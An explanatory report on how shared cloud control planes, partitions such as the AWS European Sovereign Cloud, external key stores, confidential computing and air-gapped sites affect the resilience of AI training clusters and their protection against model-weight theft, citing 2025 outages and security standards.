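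*Advice for building resilient systems in AWS*, by an engineer at the American bank Capital One, suggests a way to move scheduled work between regions without reconfiguring anything. The same jobs start in both regions, but each first reads a small database table, copied between the regions, to check whether its region is the active one. To move the work, an operator changes the table from the healthy region. A developer could use this method to control which site writes a model's checkpoints. But copying between Virginia and other regions lagged for almost three hours in October 2025, so a job that can't read a current value from the table should stop. Otherwise both sites might do the work at once.

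Atlassian, which makes the project software Jira, had prepared for the loss of a region and still had trouble worldwide. Its internal services normally switch to a backup region within three minutes. Atlassian (2025) reports two fallbacks that failed on 20 October:

- Servers that deliver Jira's pages in every region read their settings from a database in Virginia. They had a stored copy to fall back on, but a bug prevented them from loading it after a restart. For 47 minutes, Jira pages often failed to load in all regions.
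- Regional login systems needed a database in Virginia to update users' profiles. The switch to a second database failed, and for 2 hours and 42 minutes some people in every region couldn't start a new session.

Atlassian has fixed both defects. They had gone unnoticed because a fallback does nothing until the main system fails, so the only good test is to cut off the main system deliberately. A developer that relies on spare servers or a second region would have to test its cluster the same way.

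According to BTW Media, AWS customers who want automatic notices about global services such as IAM need to set up a rule in the Virginia region, so even learning of a failure can depend on that region.

These measures do not change which systems have authority over the cluster. IAM can grant access to a spare server as easily as to one in use, and a second site with its own copy of the weights gives a thief another place to try to steal them.

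### Cells and shards

A cell is a small, complete copy of a service that handles only some of the service's customers. All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* describes how AWS divides HyperPlane, the internal system behind its Network Load Balancer, into cells. If one cell breaks, customers in the others should not notice.

The load balancer errors of October 2025 occurred anyway, because they came from late network configurations and a separate health-checking system. Cells work well against a fault that starts inside one of them, but much less well when they all receive the same misleading information from outside.

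Providers can also assign each customer to several cells at random, as Microsoft now does with groups of processes in Front Door. AWS's *Fault Isolation* compares this method, called shuffle sharding, to dealing cards. A deck of 54 cards, including two jokers, has more than 300,000 possible four-card hands. Suppose a service has 54 cells and gives each customer four:

possible hands = (54 × 53 × 52 × 51) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 316,251

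If one customer's faulty settings crash all four of its cells, any other customer has a 1 in 316,251 chance of losing all four too. The chance of losing at least one is about 27%, but that customer almost always has others to use.

The same arithmetic applies to theft only if a key from one cell doesn't work in the others. At Cosmos DB, one signing key opened accounts in every region, so dividing the service into thousands of cells would not have slowed an intruder who had that key. Assigning customers to cells at random can also protect secrets less well than it protects uptime. If each of a customer's four cells can read the customer's data, an intruder needs to break into only one of them, and any one cell serves about 7% of customers. An AI developer would be better off alone in a cell with its own keys and administrators.

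### Keys the customer holds

A developer can store encrypted weights with a provider and keep the keys elsewhere. AWS's *Design approach*, an overview of the European Sovereign Cloud, lists two ways for customers to do this: bringing their own keys or using an external key store.

A customer who brings a key to AWS's key service gives that service a working copy, so an intruder who controls the service can use the key. With an external key store, AWS has to send a request to a system outside its cloud each time it needs the key, and the customer can refuse. During an outage like the one in October 2025, a company that couldn't withdraw a thief's permissions through AWS's Virginia region could switch off its external key store to stop further decryption, although files the thief had already decrypted would remain readable.

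Adding a key store gives the cluster another system that has to work. In the earlier example of a cluster that needs five services, a key store that works 99.9% of the time raises downtime from about 4.4 hours a year to about 13. That overstates the harm to a run in progress, because machines that have already loaded their keys can continue for a while. But the run would need the key store again after a restart, and probably when a broken server is replaced.

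Storing keys externally also doesn't verify who is requesting them. An intruder who takes over the cloud's identity service may be able to impersonate the training cluster, and the key store would then release the key because the request looked normal. The cluster needs a way to prove its identity without relying on the provider.

### Hardware that proves what it runs

Confidential computing is one such method. It keeps data encrypted in a computer's memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the chip. Before the developer releases the weights, the machine has to prove what software it is running, a step called attestation:

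1. The chip maker gives each processor a secret signing key.
2. When the machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint.
4. The developer's key system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
5. If they match, the key system sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected part of that machine can read.

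An intruder with full administrator rights could still start or shut down servers, but a server with altered software would have the wrong fingerprint and wouldn't get the key. This removes much of the authority that IAM or Entra ID would otherwise have over running machines. Some of that authority passes to the chip maker and to whoever approves the software. If the approved software has a flaw that lets it leak the weights, attestation will confirm only that the flawed version is running.

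Physical access is a harder problem because the provider's staff have it. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed less than $1,000 of equipment between a processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from machines with Intel's and AMD's protections. They could then use those keys to undermine the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs. Guards, cameras and locked racks are therefore still necessary even if all the data in memory is encrypted.

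AWS says that Nitro, the hardware and software beneath its virtual servers, gives its employees no way to reach customers' data on EC2, and it has put this in its service terms. The British security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. This is useful evidence against the most direct worry, that an employee could log in and copy the weights. But reviewing the design doesn't verify every machine AWS operates, and the promise doesn't cover checkpoints in storage or the permissions that protect them.

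### What a separate partition cuts

Virginia's identity service has no authority in other partitions, because credentials from the commercial partition don't work there. AWS's *Partitions* calls this a "hard boundary". Prowler, which makes a tool for auditing cloud accounts, lists seven AWS partitions besides the new European one. They are the commercial partition, GovCloud, China and four for classified government work, whose names begin with "aws-iso".

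| | GovCloud | China | European Sovereign Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | Two in the United States | Two | One, in Brandenburg, Germany |
| Identity system | Its own | Its own | Its own |
| Operator | AWS | Chinese companies | AWS subsidiaries with staff in the EU |
| Known ties to commercial AWS | Software; a partner account for each customer | Software | Software; some operational data; parent company |

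AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud on 15 January 2026. AWS puts the investment at about €7.8 billion (Chizhik, 2026, *AWS Sovereign Cloud*). The aim is to keep both the control plane and the data plane in Europe and have Europeans run them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud*.

It has more of its own systems than an ordinary region. Besides identity, AWS planned separate accounts, billing and DNS, a security operations centre, and a certificate authority. Its DNS servers have names under European domains, so finding them doesn't depend on the organisation that runs ".com". According to AWS, it also has no equivalent of the worldwide address for temporary credentials, so programs have to use the regional one and customers can't leave the worldwide default in place by mistake.

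AWS also allows only staff in the EU to operate the partition, and plans to move gradually to EU citizens only. tecRacer's *Working with AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (2026) describes a new German parent company with three subsidiaries, for infrastructure, certificates and employment. An intruder who steals an administrator's login in Seattle therefore shouldn't be able to access anything in Brandenburg.

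### Did partitions stay up in October 2025?

AWS's GovCloud and China regions probably kept working during the outage, but the public evidence is thin. AWS doesn't mention them in its report on the outage, although it describes several effects outside Virginia. Their separate identity systems also make it unlikely that the failed sign-ins spread to them. The European Sovereign Cloud provides no evidence because it didn't open until three months later.

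Reports of trouble at US government agencies are consistent with this, because an agency gets GovCloud's separation only for the systems it puts there. NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, started getting alarms nine minutes after DynamoDB failed, and the failure affected virtually all of its satellite service's products (NOAA, 2025). NOAA traced the problem to services in us-east-1, which is in the commercial partition.

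GovCloud has had outages of its own. On 13 August 2025, DynamoDB Streams, which passes on changes in database tables to other programs, failed for about two hours in GovCloud's eastern region. The archived notice *Increased error rates and increased latencies* (2025) attributes the failure to a planned change to the underlying network and lists 14 other affected services, including Lambda. IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2025) reproduces a matching notice for the western region, with the same start time and cause. AWS said on GovCloud's fifteenth anniversary that it had added a second region in 2018 to make GovCloud more resilient. Yet one change evidently disrupted both regions on the same morning, so the partition that separated them from Virginia did not isolate them from each other.

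MongoDB, a database company, runs a separate cloud for government customers, and that separation contained one failure in 2025 but not another. MongoDB's *Atlas for Government Partial Outage* (2025) describes an evening in August when the government control plane was unreachable, but the commercial cloud and the government databases already running were unaffected. Two months later, MongoDB (2025) reported that some customers who log in through their own company's identity system couldn't get into either cloud. It is unclear from the notice whether the two clouds shared a login service or only the same faulty software. The distinction made little practical difference to customers who had counted on the government cloud failing separately.

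None of this is enough to compare the reliability of partitions. IncidentHub's *The Definitive AWS Outage Report 2025* counts 38 AWS outages that year, so one outage that a partition escaped, even the largest, is a small sample.

### What partitions still share

The most important shared part is the software. AWS's global teams still develop the services that run in Brandenburg, while the European staff control the systems there. If an engineer elsewhere introduces a bug, or an intruder inserts malicious code, it can reach Brandenburg in an ordinary update unless the local staff notice it. A cloud contains so much software that they would probably notice only changes that caused trouble.

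The October 2025 race condition shows how this could happen by accident. AWS switched off its DynamoDB DNS automation worldwide because the same code was running elsewhere. AWS doesn't say whether "worldwide" included GovCloud and China. If those regions ran the code too, they had the same defect, and only chance kept the failure from occurring there first.

Some information also leaves the EU. AWS says that customers' files and settings, including their permissions, stay there, but internal measurements may leave so that global teams can help with capacity, performance and security. European staff can also consult specialists abroad under rules that AWS promises to monitor. A specialist who can only advise has much less authority than one who can log in, but an engineer facing a serious outage may simply follow the advice.

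Ownership may also limit separation. Wittig (2026), in *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (EUSC)*, thinks AWS did a great job technically, but notes that the German companies belong to the American one, which leads critics to question their legal independence. AWS replies that no request since July 2020 has led it to disclose to the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. That record is reassuring about past data requests, but it doesn't settle whether a government could pressure the parent company to change the software or stop supplying it.

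The partition therefore protects best against stolen credentials and least against a bad update. Either could expose an AI developer's model weights, so the partition is a considerable improvement but not full separation.

### What a partition costs

Wittig's company moved its products to the European Sovereign Cloud soon after it opened. By March 2026 it had run into these problems:

- The region had two availability zones, although AWS normally has at least three.
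- Many services were missing, including CloudFront, the single sign-on service IAM Identity Center, and two security products, Inspector and Security Hub.
- Some services that were available lacked features they have elsewhere.
- Customers had to open support tickets to raise limits that AWS normally raises automatically.
- The cheapest comparable support plan cost at least €86 a month, against $29 in the commercial partition. The top plan cost about the same in both.
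- The same two people had answered all of the company's support requests.

Some of these problems exist because the product is new. For example, IAM Identity Center has since become available there. AWS still doesn't offer replication of it across regions there, but this would require a second region, and there is only one.

The more serious drawback is having only one region. A company there no longer depends on Virginia, but everything it runs is in Brandenburg. If it wants a backup site, it has to use another provider or another partition, without shared credentials or AWS's copying tools. GovCloud customers have a second region, though it did little to help users of DynamoDB Streams in August 2025.

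No provider has publicly announced a partition for a single AI developer, perhaps because the provider would have to keep hundreds of services running in yet another place indefinitely. Money is probably not the main obstacle for the largest AI developers. The €7.8 billion for the European Sovereign Cloud is less than a tenth of what Anthropic agreed to spend on AWS technology over ten years.

### Disconnected regions and sites

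The next step is to cut the network connection as well. AWS already runs classified regions with no link to the public internet for American intelligence and defence customers. AWS (2025) announced another, called Secret-West.

Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, which Google sells for use in customers' own buildings, runs Google's software on local machines and needs no connection to Google Cloud or the internet, even for management. The customer, Google or another company can operate it. It has its own identity system and control planes, so the blank policy that crashed Service Control in every Google Cloud region in June 2025 could not have reached it over a network. Customers have also been able to run Gemini models on it since 2025.

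AWS Outposts racks also stand in the customer's building, but they depend on control planes in their parent region. If the connection breaks, servers already running on the rack continue, and people on the local network can still reach them. The customer can't launch, stop or resize servers, because those commands go through the region. Programs that need fresh credentials may fail later. AWS designed Outposts for sites with a reliable connection, and it doesn't suit an AI developer who wants to avoid relying on a shared control plane.

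A cluster's physical location therefore need not determine how much it depends on outside control. A rack in a developer's basement can depend on a region 1,000 kilometres away for authority, while a disconnected cluster in the provider's own data centre may have hardly any such dependence.

Disconnection also changes who could steal the weights. When Google puts a disconnected copy of Gemini on a customer's premises, an intruder in Google's central systems can't reach it, but the customer's staff have physical access to the machines. Protecting the copy then depends on hardware encryption, locks, guards and contracts. A developer that disconnects its own training site doesn't hand weights to customers, but it must trust everyone who works there.

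A disconnected site still needs updates. Staff usually carry them in on storage devices or send them through a one-way connection, after checking the provider's signature, which proves only that the provider sent the update. This gives the site time to see whether an update causes trouble elsewhere. A site that waited a day would have avoided Google's blank policy fields, because engineers would have withdrawn them well before then. But waiting doesn't expose a flaw like the one in Microsoft's email gateways, which had no obvious effect for more than three months.

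Delaying updates also leaves known security holes open. A site that imports updates once a month waits 15 days on average for a fix, and up to 30, while Microsoft repaired the Entra ID flaw worldwide in three days.

Finally, a separated cluster needs people to run it. Keeping one security analyst on duty at all hours takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness. A site that also needs on-call specialists in storage, networks, identity and chips would soon need dozens of people, any of whom an attacker could bribe, threaten or fool.

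### Do shared control planes make clusters safer?

A large provider can afford better security than almost any of its customers. It sees attacks on thousands of companies, can look for the same pattern everywhere, and can repair a flaw without waiting for customers to act. Microsoft closed the security hole in Cosmos DB within 48 hours of Wiz's report, then searched its records for intruders. If every customer had run a separate copy, some would probably still be vulnerable. A developer that leaves the shared control plane loses these advantages and may have to rely on a small team that has never seen a serious attack.

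For most companies this argument is convincing. A business that struggles to install updates on its laptops shouldn't run its own identity service.

This argument is weaker for a leading AI developer, for three reasons. First, some of the flaws that providers repaired so quickly were dangerous because the systems were shared. The Entra ID flaw let an attacker in one organisation act as an administrator in another. An identity service with only one customer would not have needed that fix, because an attacker would have had no other organisation to attack from. Its administrators would still need to fix other flaws themselves.

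Central monitoring also has a mixed record. The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the Chinese intrusion of 2023, and most other victims lacked the logs they would have needed to detect it. During the November 2026 outage, Microsoft's email and some of its security products had problems at the same time. A developer whose monitoring runs on separate systems would at least not lose its cluster and its monitoring to the same fault.

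A central fix is fast because the provider has the authority to change the software on every machine, and an intruder would want that same authority. If a provider can change every machine within three days to repair it, the same access can be used within three days to make a change that enables theft. A developer can't allow instant repairs from outside without also making other instant changes from outside possible.

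A company doesn't have to make the same choice for all its systems, though. Public chatbots need fast connections to millions of users and new features every week, so their websites belong on the shared cloud. Training clusters and checkpoint stores need far fewer connections. A developer could keep those in a separate partition or site, test updates before accepting them, and send copies of security logs out through a one-way link so that a larger team can monitor them. These machines would still get patches later than the shared cloud, but an attacker would first have to find a way to reach them.

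The weights used to serve the chatbot remain a problem because they are as valuable as the copy in the training cluster but have to be close to the users. Encrypted memory and limits on outgoing data matter most where these weights are served.

### What standards for model weights require

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights introduced the five security levels now in common use. Level one protects against amateurs, level three against criminal gangs and insiders, level four against routine operations by the most capable states, and level five against the operations those states consider most important.

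Many of RAND's recommendations resemble the options above. RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, and use confidential computing. For level five, it also recommends completely isolated networks and physical limits on how much data can leave them.

A limit on outgoing data slows theft even if an intruder controls every permission. A thief could copy 675 gigabytes in an hour and a half at one gigabit per second, but would need about two months at one megabit per second. The slower rate could still carry plain-text answers to roughly 600 people at once, if each receives 50 tokens a second and a token takes four bytes. That limit would suit a research cluster but not a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

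The SL5 Task Force, a group of security and AI specialists, is working out how developers and data-centre operators could reach level five in practice. Work on this has to start early, because builders can't easily add an isolated network or shielded rooms to a finished data centre. Spare servers and regional addresses contribute almost nothing at this level. A separate partition helps against stolen logins, but one that accepts unchecked software from a large global company would have trouble meeting a standard meant to stop the most capable states.

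AI companies' own frameworks have been less specific about providers. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 matches its recommended protections to RAND's levels. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to document how its models would meet its security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. To do that properly for a cluster on AWS, Anthropic would need to know which AWS systems have authority over the cluster. But the policy didn't explicitly require a map of those systems, and RAND's main recommendations don't include one either.

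BTW Media points out that only the provider can authoritatively list every dependency between its internal services. Without that list, a developer can harden every system it knows about and still miss a dependency like the IAM lookup in Redshift.

### Can financial regulators obtain a map?

Banks have the same problem, and their regulators have gone further. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, financial companies must keep a register of their technology suppliers, including important subcontractors. The EU's supervisory authorities can also designate critical providers and oversee them directly. In November 2025 they named 19, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The authorities can demand documents, question staff and inspect sites. If a provider refuses, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each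 day of delay, for up to six months.

The register wouldn't reveal much about shared control planes, because it lists contracts, not the calls between AWS services. An overseer could learn more by using its power to demand documents. It could ask AWS which services in Frankfurt depend on systems in Virginia and expect an answer.

Britain's rules come closer to requiring a map of a provider's dependencies. A provider that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system must, within a year, identify the people, technology, buildings and other resources behind each important service and document how they depend on one another. But the rules bind only designated providers, and the Treasury hadn't designated any when AWS failed in October 2025. The chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee wrote to ask why.

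Regulators have good reason to keep such maps confidential, because an attacker could use one to choose targets. An AI developer therefore can't just borrow the banks' version. The maps are also made to protect financial stability, so they are more likely to record what could stop a payment than who could read a file. A developer would also need to record whether each system can read the weights, change the software around them, or give someone else access.

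Some of the work would overlap, however, because a bank in Frankfurt and an AI cluster in Indiana may get their permissions from the same IAM control plane in Virginia even if they share no machines. European supervisors can require AWS to explain that system because banks use it. An AI developer has no such legal power, but one that has promised to pay AWS more than $100 billion could make the same explanation a condition of its contract.
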